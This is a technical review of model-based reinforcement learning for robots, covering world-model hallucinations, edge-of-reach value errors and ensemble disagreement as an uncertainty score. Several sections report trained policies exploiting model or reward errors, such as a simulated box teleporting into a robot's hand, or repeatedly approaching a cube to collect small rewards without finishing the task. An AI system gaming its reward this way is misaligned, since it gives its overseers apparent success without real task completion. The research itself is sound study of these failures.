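When ε is 1, the most an agent can earn in one step, the formula for the safe horizon reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with δ = 0.01 has a safe horizon of 11 steps. Extending the horizon to 101 steps requires reducing the error a hundredfold, to δ = 0.0001. A two-state example reaches the limit given by the formula, so a longer horizon would not be safe for every pair of models with the same δ.

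The formula's guaranteed maximum can be far above the largest reversal for a particular pair of models. The paper computes the largest reversals in a three-state example with γ = 0.9, where returns can't exceed 10. A pair of models with δ = 0.81 had a largest reversal of 0.66, while the guaranteed maximum was 8.79. Another pair was closer together, with δ = 0.64, but had a larger reversal of 4.35, with a guaranteed maximum of 8.52. The damage depends on the direction of the model error as well as its size.

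At the corridor's wall, δ is 1 and H is 1 + ε. With γ = 0.9, the formula therefore rules out only reversals larger than 9, in a task where no return exceeds 1. A shorter horizon does help, because if γ is below 0.5, the nearer reward on the left outweighs the imagined one on the right, and the model ranks the two plans correctly. But the agent would then also ignore distant rewards that are real.

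The theory has three limitations when applied to a robot. It assumes finitely many states and actions, whereas camera images and joint angles are continuous. It shows that a reversed pair exists, but not whether training will find it or how much harm it will do. And δ depends on states and actions with no data, so it can't be determined from the recordings. Experiments are needed to measure how often exploitation does harm in practice.

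### Rising success in the model

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language-action policies, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It took a policy trained by imitation and improved it inside a video world model with about 5 billion parameters. A separate classifier evaluated each predicted frame and gave a reward of 1 if the task appeared complete.

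The training algorithm generates a group of rollouts from the same starting point and makes the actions in the better ones more likely. A false success is therefore particularly harmful. If seven of eight rollouts fail and the world model wrongly shows the eighth succeeding, the update reinforces the actions that led to the hallucination.

In tests on LIBERO, the policy's success inside the world model kept rising during the first phase of training, while its success in the actual simulator lagged behind. The team then ran the improved policy in the simulator, added the new recordings to the training data and refined the world model. After that, success in the model and in the simulator agreed more closely. The table gives the average success on two of the four LIBERO task suites, starting from a policy that had seen one demonstration per task.

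| Data used to train the world model | Success after training in the model |
|---|---|
| No training in the model (starting policy) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 recordings of the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 recordings of the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 of the starting policy and 1,000 of the improved policy | 82.5% |

Adding a thousand more recordings of the old policy raised success by 1.7 points, while adding a thousand of the new policy raised it by 6.7. This fits the explanation that the policy had moved into situations the model predicted poorly. The first model had still raised success by 25.8 points, so the policy's exploitation of model errors reduced the benefit of training but did not eliminate it.

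Starting some rollouts near the critical moment of a task also helped; without this, the final figure fell from 82.5% to 79.7%. Jiang and colleagues argue that rollouts from the beginning of a task can go wrong before the decisive contact and then show success where the real attempt failed.

On physical robots, the full method raised average success from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise AgileX arm. Each average covers three tasks, with 30 trials per task. WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a video model without these safeguards, reached 64.5% on the Franka and 18.9% on the AgileX. The two methods used different video models, so the safeguards may not explain the whole difference.

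Exploration can create bad samples. A policy needs some random variation in its actions to discover improvements, but independent noise at each moment makes the movement jerky and degrades the model's predictions. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses noise that stays coherent over a whole chunk of actions. It also splits long tasks into stages with separate starting points and rewards. Together with a redesigned world model, these changes raised the success rate on a four-stage phone-packaging task from 30% to 75%.

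### Training for too long

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest report of real performance getting worse. Its main world model learned from 30 hours of autonomous play, in which a robot arm followed varied instructions generated by another AI model. A comparison model learned from 6 hours of human demonstrations, and its most common error was predicting a success that didn't happen in reality.

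The team took policies trained on only 5 to 10 demonstrations and improved them inside each world model. They kept the original policy network frozen and trained a small additional network to steer its actions. The reward at each step was the increase in task progress, as estimated by a separate reward model. Rollouts started from 10 to 20 recorded arrangements of the objects, and they tested each saved version of a policy in 20 trials on the real arm.

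Training in the play-based model improved real success rates by up to 65%. Training in the demonstration-based model brought smaller gains and became unstable. Policies trained there began to exploit failures that the model misclassified as successes, and their real success rates fell. The play-based model had five times as much data, so the type of data alone doesn't explain its advantage.

Prolonged training could also do harm. Small errors in predicted depth, contact or control response shift the boundary between success and failure, so some trajectories that succeed in the model fail on the robot. The longer a policy trains, the more it can specialise in such trajectories. Yin and colleagues found that apparent gains in the model then coincided with lower success on the robot, especially when the policy kept returning to a few highly rewarded situations. Twenty trials give only a rough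 measure of success. If the true rate is 50%, results typically vary by about 11 percentage points, so a modest fall between two versions could be chance.

Several policies trained in the comparison models exploited model errors, earning high rewards for actions that made no sense in reality, yet they often worked well on the real arm. Yin and colleagues suggest that the real robot never entered the situations where the model gave false rewards. In the corridor, this explanation would hold if the policy chose wrongly only at the impossible position 8. The harm comes from choosing an action at position 5 in order to reach position 8.

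Yin and colleagues recommend using real trials to decide when to stop training early, or keeping the policy close to its starting point. Other methods penalise doubtful samples.

### A box that jumped into a robot's hand

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it. The policy learned from scratch inside a video world model with 1.4 billion parameters, which was first trained on 16.5 hours of unstructured play on the real robot.

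The policy exploited two kinds of error in the generated samples. In one, it moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In the other, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it. A likely cause is that a hand in a lifting pose usually held a box in the recordings, so the model learned to associate the pose with a held box without learning that the hand must touch the box to hold it.

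To repair the model, the team ran the exploiting policy on the real robot, where the box did not move, added those recordings to the training data and fine-tuned the model. They then trained a new policy to look for further exploits and repeated the process. Each of the seven rounds added between 0.19 and 1.00 hours of data, for a total of 4.4 hours. In replays of the two original exploits, the box no longer moved by itself in the repaired model's predictions.

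Running an exploiting policy in the real environment is an efficient way to collect corrective data because the policy visits the states where the model is wrong. In the corridor, an agent that always steps right would hit the wall on its third step, which would add the missing transition to the data. This method doesn't find obstacles that the model wrongly predicts, however. If the model showed a nonexistent wall on the left, no policy trained in it would go there, so the new data wouldn't correct the error.

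The final policy lifted the real box in 8 out of 10 attempts, compared with 7 for a policy trained by imitation. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained in the unrepaired model, so it doesn't show how much the repair helped. Another policy, trained in the same repaired model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded only once, so removing the visible exploits did not guarantee a good policy.

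### Do fewer hallucinations mean better policies?

If hallucinations mislead policies, a generator that produces fewer of them should be more useful for training. Khose, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of this in *WFM-Eval*, presented at workshops of the computer vision conference CVPR. They tracked objects in generated robot videos and compared them with the real recordings. Their severity score counts objects that appear from nowhere, vanish, jump or drift, and gives the most weight to those that appear from nowhere.

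NVIDIA's video model Cosmos Predict2 had a lower severity score than its successor, Predict2.5, on videos of a humanoid from the GR1 dataset (0.406 against 0.501). The researchers then adapted both models to predict actions and tested the resulting policies on LIBERO. The policy based on Predict2 succeeded in 95.45% of trials, compared with 86.70% for the one based on Predict2.5. On long tasks, the success rates were 89.6% and 69.4%, respectively.

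The agreement is weak evidence because, with only two models, a random ranking would match the policy results half the time. The ranking also depends on the videos chosen. On AgiBot, a dataset of two-armed robots in kitchens, Predict2.5 scored slightly better than Predict2 (0.682 against 0.699, where lower is better), which would have predicted the wrong policy. The description of the experiment mentions fine-tuning on LIBERO data and 50 demonstrations per task, but it doesn't establish that the policies learned from generated video.

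### Errors in states and errors in rewards

A false success can come from the world model, which predicts the wrong state, or from the reward model, which misjudges a state. Write R for the true reward of a state, R̂ for the reward model's estimate, s′ for the real next state and ŝ′ for the predicted one. The total error in the reward is then

R̂(ŝ′) − R(s′) = [ R̂(ŝ′) − R(ŝ′) ] + [ R(ŝ′) − R(s′) ]

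The first bracket is the reward model's error on the state it was given, and the second is the effect of the wrong state. In the corridor, the reward rule is known, so the first bracket is zero. Suppose instead that the model included the wall, but a camera-based reward model scored position 7 as if it were position 9. Every predicted position would be correct, but two steps right would still appear to earn 0.9, more than the 0.405 on the left.

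Both kinds occurred in the work of Amigo and colleagues. The jumping box was a state error, because the reward would have been correct if the box had really reached the hand. In another task, a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal. Frames that resembled the demonstrated behaviour earned a reward of 1, and frames with the cube in the goal earned 10. With short training episodes, a policy trained with PPO repeatedly approached the cube and backed away, collecting rewards of 1 without finishing the task. This behaviour would earn those rewards even if the predicted images contained no errors.

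General-purpose AI models that judge video are not yet an easy substitute for a trained reward model. Khose and colleagues asked five of them whether generated videos showed a completed task, and the best agreed with human raters 74.4% of the time. Some tended to report success when the task was incomplete, which is the more dangerous mistake for training. Yin and colleagues also used such a model to provide rewards and found that its incorrect judgments often destabilised training.

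Running the exploiting actions on the real robot can show whether the world model or the reward model is at fault. The world model is wrong if the actions lead to different states than predicted, and the reward model is wrong if the states match but it gives a high score to a real failure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests making a similar distinction for simulators in general by looking for a loophole in the reward and checking whether a scripted policy can reproduce the impossible behaviour.

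The two faults need different data. Recordings of real movements correct the world model, while labels on successes and failures correct the reward model. *On Training in Imagination*, by Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, derives a formula for dividing a fixed data budget between the two kinds of data, according to ArXivIQ's (2026) summary. Even when both models are accurate, value estimates can go wrong at edge-of-reach states, which fixed-length rollouts reach only at their last step.

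## How short rollouts corrupt value estimates even when the model is right

Learning from generated samples can fail even when every sample is correct. Short rollouts keep prediction errors from building up, but they stop at states whose future rewards the algorithm has to estimate. If the algorithm never trains those estimates, they can be badly wrong, and training then spreads the error to other states.

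### The Bellman update

Most algorithms that learn values from a world model use the *Bellman update*. It works like the Q-learning rule, except that the policy π picks the next action:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

Training moves the estimate on the left towards the target on the right. Researchers call this use of one estimate to train another *bootstrapping*.

The update changes the estimate for s but not the one for s′. An error in the estimate for s′ can persist unless s′ is also the starting state of another transition, whose update can correct it. In a recorded episode, s′ is the starting state of the next transition. If the task ends at s′, the target is just r and requires no estimate.

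The last state of a generated rollout has no transition starting from it, so that rollout doesn't train the state's value. This is often harmless, because other rollouts pass through the same state earlier and do train it. But if rollouts reach a state only at the end, none of them train its value.

### Values of states that cannot occur

Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues (2020), in *Hallucinating Value*, described an early form of the problem in Dyna. A model can generate states that don't exist in the real environment, such as position 8 in the corridor illustration. The agent can't visit such a state, so real experience never corrects its value. That value depends on the value function's initial settings and how it generalises. They proposed that moving the values of real states towards those of simulated states makes it harder to learn a good policy.

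Their example, Borderworld, is a grid with a goal inside it and a border of unreachable cells around it. A network will probably extend the rule for free movement past the edge, as the corridor model did at the wall, and predict that the agent enters one of the unreachable cells. If that cell happens to have a high value, the agent learns to push against the wall.

Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) tested this on a 42 by 42 grid in a longer version of the work, *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*. The model was perfect except that it allowed moves into the border, and every value started at 1. Three variants of Dyna that updated the values of real states towards those of simulated states improved slightly and then stalled. After 100,000 steps, they gave high values to states beside the border, although the only reward was at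 the goal.

Two variants that avoided such updates did much better. Both used a backward model, which predicted a state that could have come before a real one. The algorithm updated the value of this simulated state towards the value of the real state, so untrained values never served as targets.

Borderworld shows that the failure can happen, but not how common it is, because the researchers built in both the faulty transitions and the high starting values. They also tried learned models on three small standard tasks. The three vulnerable variants did worse than Q-learning without a model on Catcher and Puddleworld, but two of them did better on Cartpole. The best backward variant also spreads rewards through the value function faster, so avoiding hallucinated values may not fully explain its advantage.

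Retraining the model on new experience didn't reliably solve the problem, possibly because a value that is too low keeps the agent away from a state, as a falsely predicted wall would. Aminmansour and colleagues noted that real states that the agent rarely visits can cause the same problem, because their values have had too little training.

### Edge-of-reach states

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that values can break down with no model error at all. Offline methods usually start rollouts from recorded states and stop after a few steps. For a deterministic model and rollouts of k steps, a state is *edge-of-reach* if

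- some policy reaches it at step k, and
- no policy reaches it at any step from 1 to k − 1.

In a random environment, the second condition becomes a probability below some small threshold. Generating more rollouts doesn't help, because no choice of actions brings the agent to such a state in time to take an action there.

In the corridor, two-step rollouts start from the recorded positions, 0 to 5. One step reaches position 6 at most and two steps reach 7 at most, so the positions above 6 and up to 7 are edge-of-reach. The wall at 7 does not affect this result, because no step would cross it and the model predicts every step correctly.

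Suppose the untrained value at 6.5 is 5. The most an agent can earn from there is 0.33, by taking five steps left. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving from 6 to 6.5 gets a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the step from 5 to 6 then gets 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. Going left from 5 is worth 0.405, so the policy goes right.

Sims and colleagues prove a general version of this calculation. If the value of the last state in a k-step rollout is wrong by ε, the update passes an error of γ^(k−t) ε to the state at step t. With γ = 0.99 and five-step rollouts, about 95% of the error reaches the starting state.

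This explains a large error, but values can also keep growing because the same network produces all the estimates. Raising the value at position 6 can also raise it at 6.5, which raises the next target. Suppose the estimate at 6.5 is always 1.2 times the estimate at 6. Each full update then multiplies the value at 6 by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and a hundred updates multiply it by about 2,200. The policy worsens this by favouring overestimated actions.

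### The test with true dynamics

To test whether model errors were to blame, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator itself and kept the rollouts short. They used D4RL, a 2020 collection of recordings from simulated control tasks on which most offline methods have been compared. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

The comparison method, MOBILE, subtracts a penalty where its learned models disagree. With the true dynamics there is no disagreement, so the penalty is zero. It is also zero for other methods that penalise model uncertainty, so one result represents them all. The table gives the score with the learned model, then with the true dynamics.

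| Simulated robot | Medium recordings | Mixed recordings | Medium-expert recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 74.6 → 72.2 | 71.7 → 72.2 | 108.2 → 84.9 |
| Hopper | 106.6 → 17.2 | 103.9 → 71.5 | 112.6 → 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 → 7.2 | 89.9 → 7.9 | 115.2 → 7.7 |

Medium recordings come from a partly trained policy, mixed ones from all of its training up to that point, and medium-expert ones from that policy and an expert. It isn't clear why HalfCheetah suffered so little. Broad data can't fully explain it, because Walker2d did as badly with mixed recordings as with the others.

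The swap removed the penalty along with the model errors, so the table doesn't show that accurate predictions are harmful. But without a penalty, the procedure also fails with a learned model, and its value estimates grew past 10 billion on the Walker2d medium-expert recordings. Since it fails with either model, prediction errors can't be the only cause, and the penalties must have been hiding another problem by accident.

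Anyone with a perfect simulator could avoid the failure by running full episodes. The result matters in practice because learned models are improving, and penalties based on model uncertainty shrink as accuracy rises. When Sims and colleagues blended the learned model's predictions with the true ones on Walker2d, MOPO, an older penalty method, also failed as the blend became more accurate.

The most direct evidence about the cause comes from a toy world in which an agent moves on a plane, and taking action a at position s moves it to exactly s + a. Rollouts lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. The policy improved for about 25 rounds of training, then began to drift towards places it had never tried. After about 160 rounds it reached edge-of-reach states and the value estimates diverged. The final policy moved the agent towards an arbitrary edge-of-reach point, regardless of the rewards.

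The researchers then repeated the training with correct values inserted only at the edge-of-reach states. These made up just 0.4% of the states, but correcting them eliminated the failure. This is strong evidence that untrained values caused the collapse in this world, though the fix isn't usable in practice because it requires knowing the true values.

### Taking the lowest of several estimates

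Their practical remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), trains N value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates in every target:

Qⁿ(s, a) ← r + γ min { Q¹(s′, π(s′)), …, Qᴺ(s′, π(s′)) }

The networks agree on states they were trained on, so taking the minimum changes little there. Their estimates are spread out at an edge-of-reach state, so the minimum is usually low. If three networks gave position 6.5 the values 5, 0.3 and −2, moving there from 6 would have a value of −1.8, and the agent at 5 would go left. RAVL mostly uses ten networks, plus a training term that keeps them from becoming too similar.

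With the true dynamics, RAVL scored 107.2 on Hopper medium-expert and 101.2 on Walker2d medium, where the other methods had collapsed. With learned models, its average over twelve D4RL datasets was 77.3, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 76.0 for EDAC, which takes the same minimum but uses no world model. RAVL's main advantage is therefore that it keeps working as the model improves. Its drawback is that taking the minimum also lowers the estimated value of edge-of-reach states that really are good.

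Unlike an ensemble of world models, the value networks estimate what a position is worth. At position 6.5, several world models could all predict the correct next position while the value networks give it widely different values. A score for the accuracy of generated samples would not detect this problem, because the samples are accurate.

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) gives further support for the minimum in a setting with real interaction. The paper studies search, in which an agent tries out many action sequences in its model before each move. Adding search to an algorithm called MR.Q lowered its scores, but the same search helped another algorithm, TD-MPC2, whose model was about equally accurate.

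Chang and colleagues traced the harm to the value targets. Search chose the actions in the environment, but the targets used actions from a separate learned policy, so the estimates became too high where the two differed. Taking the minimum over several value networks made search useful across more than 50 tasks. The poorly trained values here are for unfamiliar actions rather than edge-of-reach states, but the remedy is the same.

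### Would longer rollouts help?

One alternative is to ignore rewards after the last step, which removes the need for an estimate but can change which policy is best. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a case where a greedy action earns rewards immediately but the better reward lies beyond the cut-off, so the greedy policy scores highest under the shortened objective. In the corridor, no two-step plan from position 5 reaches a reward on either side, so every plan would score zero.

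Longer rollouts include later rewards and rely less on the final value estimate. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, a 2025 paper on long tasks, explains that short rollouts need many bootstrapped updates, whose biases accumulate, but long rollouts accumulate model errors.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* extends the analysis of Sims and colleagues to put the two kinds of value error in one bound. For a rollout of H steps in a given model,

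| Q(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) | ≤ Σ γ^j δ_j + γ^H ε

Here Q^π is the policy's exact value in that model, ε is the error at the final state, and the δ terms are the errors left over from fitting each update. With γ = 0.99, ε shrinks to 95% of its size after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. The bound leaves out the difference between the model and reality, which tends to grow with H.

The paper's algorithm, NEUBAY, uses no penalty and stops each rollout when the world models disagree too much. The most permissive limit, the largest disagreement on any recorded transition, often allowed hundreds of steps and gave an average score of 80.1 on twelve D4RL datasets. Lowering the limit to the 99th percentile of disagreement on recorded transitions reduced the average to 45.1, and lowering it to the 90th percentile reduced it to 22.5.

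The stricter limits made the rollouts shorter by stopping them before the models disagreed much, and the value estimates rose far above what the policies earned. If unreliable samples had been the main problem, the stricter limits should have helped. A filter that improves the average quality of the samples can therefore make the policy worse.

Very long rollouts can also cause problems. The same paper discusses ADM-v2, a parallel project that ran rollouts for whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps. ADM-v2 did best with a strong uncertainty penalty, and the longest rollouts could reduce performance when the penalty was light. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes generating the full rollout but switching to the value estimate at a point that depends on how typical the imagined states look, judged by a learned proxy for data density.

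### Telling bad samples from bad values

If a simulator is available, the first thing to try is rerunning training with the true dynamics while keeping everything else the same, including the rollout length and starting states. If training still fails, the generated samples aren't the main cause.

If training succeeds once the true dynamics replace the model, the model was at fault, but untrained values may have contributed too. In the corridor with three-step rollouts, the model's rollouts reach positions between 7 and 8 only at the last step, and those positions don't exist. Under the true dynamics, the wall stops the agent at 7, which it can already reach in two steps, so no edge-of-reach positions remain. Training would then succeed, even though the original failure required both a false position and an untrained value there.

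You can always compare predicted rewards with value estimates, even on a real robot, where you have no perfect simulator. No correct value can exceed the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. In the D4RL runs, predicted rewards averaged 3.96 per step on Walker2d medium-expert, the same as the true rewards, and stayed below 10 throughout. With γ = 0.99, the values should have stayed below 1,000. Estimates of 10 billion would require rewards of around 100 million per step, so false rewards from the model did not cause them.

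This comparison catches only gross errors. If the untrained value at position 6.5 were 0.8, every estimate in the corridor would stay below the largest possible return of 1, but the step right from 5 would still get a value of 0.648, higher than the 0.405 on the left.

Comparing the estimates with returns from real trials is a more sensitive test. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) did this for agents trained in a world model without new interaction and found a pronounced mismatch. One agent on a four-legged robot task seemed less affected by its overestimates, so a wrong value doesn't always ruin the policy. Each true value was estimated from a single real trajectory, so individual readings are noisy.

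Another control is to remove the generated data. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) tested MBPO, the branched-rollout algorithm of Janner and colleagues, on fifteen tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robots. MBPO failed to improve the policy on six of them. Without its updates on generated data, MBPO reduces to SAC, a standard algorithm that learns from real experience, so the paper attributed the failures to those updates. This control removes both bad samples and bad value targets, so it doesn't separate their effects.

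In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley (2025) found causes of the same failures other than edge-of-reach states. The model had to predict states and rewards on very different scales, which kept it from learning the rewards properly and made the value estimates too low. Predicting the change in state instead of the next state also made the samples less reliable. Methods that filter or penalise uncertain samples had the same faults until Barkley corrected the underlying model. Because edge-of-reach states make value estimates too high, the direction of the error is a useful clue to its cause.

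Sims and colleagues limit their conclusion to settings like D4RL, where the learned models are very accurate over short rollouts. Elsewhere, untrained values and model errors may occur together, so they suggest combining RAVL with an uncertainty penalty. They did this in their tests on camera images, where RAVL averaged 37.6, against 35.5 for the method it was built on, but results varied widely between runs. Keeping the penalty worked better than removing it.

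## Scoring samples by ensemble disagreement

The most common score for generated samples is ensemble disagreement, the spread among the predictions of several models trained on the same recordings. Training constrains the models only where there are data, so a wide spread suggests that the recordings don't determine the correct prediction. A narrow spread is weaker evidence that the prediction is correct, because all the models can be wrong in the same way.

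### The procedure and the formulas

1. Train N models on the recordings, giving each one different random starting weights or its own resampled copy of the data.
2. Give every model the state and action of the sample.
3. Measure the spread of the N predicted next states.

Each model, or *member*, usually predicts a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. The average of the N members' means is μ̄. For a state with one coordinate, the main scores are as follows.

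| Score | Formula | Uncertainty it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the means | √[ (1/N) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)² ] | epistemic |
| Largest deviation from the mean | max \|μᵢ − μ̄\| | epistemic, with more weight on a single outlying member |
| Largest predicted variance | max σᵢ² | mainly aleatoric |
| Total ensemble variance | (1/N) Σ (σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ̄² | both |

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also lists the largest difference between any two members' means. This difference is always between one and two times the largest deviation from μ̄, so the two measures usually rank samples similarly.

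The total variance is easier to interpret after splitting it into two parts:

total variance = (1/N) Σ σᵢ² + (1/N) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The first part is the average noise the members predict, and the second is the variance of their means. Only the second is suited to finding gaps in the training data.

A robot's state mixes angles, speeds and forces, so the coordinates need a common scale before their variances are averaged. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normalises the predicted changes in state, then averages the variance between the members' predictions over all coordinates. It counts the predicted reward as one more coordinate, so the score also rises when the members disagree only about the reward.

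### From deep ensembles to PETS

The modern recipe comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained networks to predict a mean μ and a variance σ² for each output y by minimising

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term penalizes a large predicted variance, and the second penalizes errors that are large relative to that variance. For a given average squared error, the loss is lowest when σ² equals that average, so the network learns the size of its typical error on the training data.

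They recommended five networks by default. Each was trained on the whole dataset, with its own random starting weights and data order. They also tried *bootstrapping*, which gives each network a dataset of the original size, drawn at random with replacement from the original. This made the results worse, probably because each network was then trained on only about 63% of the distinct records.

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, brought such ensembles to world models with an algorithm called PETS. It uses five networks trained on bootstrapped data. PETS chooses actions with a planner rather than a trained policy. At each step, the planner tries many action sequences in the model, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again.

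PETS evaluates an action sequence by starting 20 simulated copies of the current state and moving each one forward with samples from an ensemble member's predictions. In one variant, each copy keeps the same member for the whole rollout. Differences between the members' averages then show epistemic uncertainty, while the spread among copies that share a member shows aleatoric uncertainty. The other variant picks a new member for each copy at every step, which prevents differences between members from building up.

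On a simulated running robot, PETS matched SAC's performance with 8 times fewer samples and PPO's with 125 times fewer. Chua and colleagues also compared simpler models. Ensembles of networks that predict their own variance generally did best, followed by a single network of that kind, then an ensemble of plain networks, then a single plain network. The method used to carry predictions forward in time mattered less.

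This ranking is evidence that uncertainty estimates help planning, but it doesn't test whether disagreement matches prediction error. A single network with a noise estimate did better than an ensemble without one, so disagreement can't account for the whole benefit.

Chua and colleagues warned that a network's predicted variance takes arbitrary values outside the training data. This is a reason to doubt that the largest variance predicted by any network in an ensemble indicates missing data, although *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) describes it as capturing uncertainty from both missing data and noise. The same paper cites earlier tests in which no formula for estimating uncertainty did best in every environment.

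### Three models of the corridor

In the corridor illustration, suppose that three members have learned slightly different versions of the rule for free movement:

f_c(s, a) = s + a + c (s − 2.5), with c = −0.02, 0 and 0.02

The recordings cover positions 0 to 5, where no member is wrong by more than 0.05. Errors this small normally remain after training. The standard deviation of the three predictions is about 0.0163 times the distance from position 2.5. The table shows a full step to the right.

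| Position | Three predictions | Spread | True next position | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.50, 3.50, 3.50 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.95, 6.00, 6.05 | 0.041 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 6.93, 7.00, 7.07 | 0.057 | 7 | 0 |
| 6.5 | 7.42, 7.50, 7.58 | 0.065 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 7.91, 8.00, 8.09 | 0.073 | 7 | 1 |

The spread rises away from the data, as it should, but at position 7 it is about 0.073 while the true error is 1, so it is nearly 14 times too small. All three members share the same false law, in which the agent moves freely with no wall, and differ only in its slope. A thousand members with slopes scattered in the same way would have about the same spread.

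In this example, the score also depends only on the position. A full step left from 7 has the same spread, 0.073, but the average prediction, 6, is exactly right. Disagreement measures how little the data constrain a prediction, and a poorly constrained prediction can still be correct.

The order of the scores is more useful than their size. A cut-off of 0.06 would remove the two wrong samples in the table and keep the three correct ones, but the recordings provide no basis for choosing 0.06. The largest disagreement on recorded positions is 0.041, and a cut-off at that value would also remove the correct sample at position 6.

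Noise can make even this ranking less clear if the score includes it. Suppose the floor is slippery, so each step is equally likely to land anywhere within 0.1 of its target, and the members have learned this. The square root of the total variance is then 0.058 at position 2.5, in the middle of the data, and 0.093 at position 7. The standard deviation of the means is still 0 and 0.073 at those positions.

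*Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization* includes a theorem with conditions under which ensemble disagreement stays above some positive level outside the support of the training data. However, a score well above zero can still be far smaller than the error, as it is at the wall.

### RWM-U on real robots

The strongest practical case for scoring samples by disagreement comes from physical robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) presents RWM-U, a system for the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. Its world model has one recurrent network, the *trunk*, which summarises the last 32 time steps. Five small output networks, or *heads*, each use this summary to predict a mean and a variance for the robot's next state. The average of the five means is the prediction, and the spread among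 them is the disagreement score.

Training the model on 6 million recorded transitions took about an hour. A policy was then trained in 4,096 imagined environments at once, using 100-step rollouts, with the ensemble's disagreement subtracted from its reward. A weak penalty produced policies that scored well in the model but stumbled or collided on the robots, while an overly strong one left the robots barely moving.

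For their main test on the real ANYmal, Li and colleagues varied the share of real recordings in a dataset of one million transitions. The policy that collected the recordings scored 0.79, and a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in a carefully tuned simulator scored 0.88.

| Simulated transitions | Real transitions | Score on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
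| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 ± 0.04 |

The policy trained on the best mixture did better than the policy that collected the data, which is the aim of offline learning. Its lead of 0.03 over the simulator-trained policy is only as large as the variation reported for its own score. When the share of real data rose further, scores fell and more attempts failed. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of falls and other risky events in the real recordings. All four policies trained with the disagreement penalty, so the penalty didn't make up for the missing events.

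Li and colleagues also plotted disagreement against the model's error over a long rollout and found that the two rose together. They concluded that disagreement was a reliable measure of trust. A plot like this can show that disagreement rises with error, but not whether it is the right size.

### Right ranking, wrong scale

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested both properties using the released RWM-U model and ten 20-second recordings of ANYmal, which yielded 20 separate trajectories of 400 steps. Singh also rebuilt the model from its description so that some tests could use recordings a model had certainly never seen.

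Disagreement ranked the errors well. Over rollouts of 100 steps, its rank correlation with error was 0.90, where 1 means that the two put all predictions in the same order. Both quantities tend to grow during a rollout, so a simple step counter would also correlate with the error, but disagreement ranked the errors better than the counter at every tested length from 8 steps up. Disagreement also did better than the size of the model's predicted movement, which likewise requires no extra computation, on 70 shorter stretches, but the planned test on whole trajectories was inconclusive.

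The ensemble's spread was far too small. If errors follow a Gaussian distribution and the standard deviation is right, 68% of them fall within one standard deviation. Only 16% of the errors fell within the ensemble's spread after one step, and only 4.6% over 100 steps. Reaching 68% would have required multiplying the spread by 6.6 at one step, by 31 over 100 steps and by 42 over 368 steps. The weight of a reward penalty can correct for a constant factor, but not for one that grows with the length of the rollout.

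Much of the growing gap comes from giving every ensemble member the same input at each step. In the rollout Singh tested, that input is the average of the members' previous predictions, so the spread reflects only the latest step. When Singh instead let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%.

The corridor shows the same effect. The agent starts at position 5 and takes four full steps right. The average prediction is almost the same under both methods.

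| Step | Average prediction | True position | Error | Spread, average fed back | Spread, members rolled out separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

Rolling out each member separately makes the spread after four steps almost three times as large, because each member's small error carries over into its next prediction. The spread is still about an eighth of the error, because none of the members models a wall.

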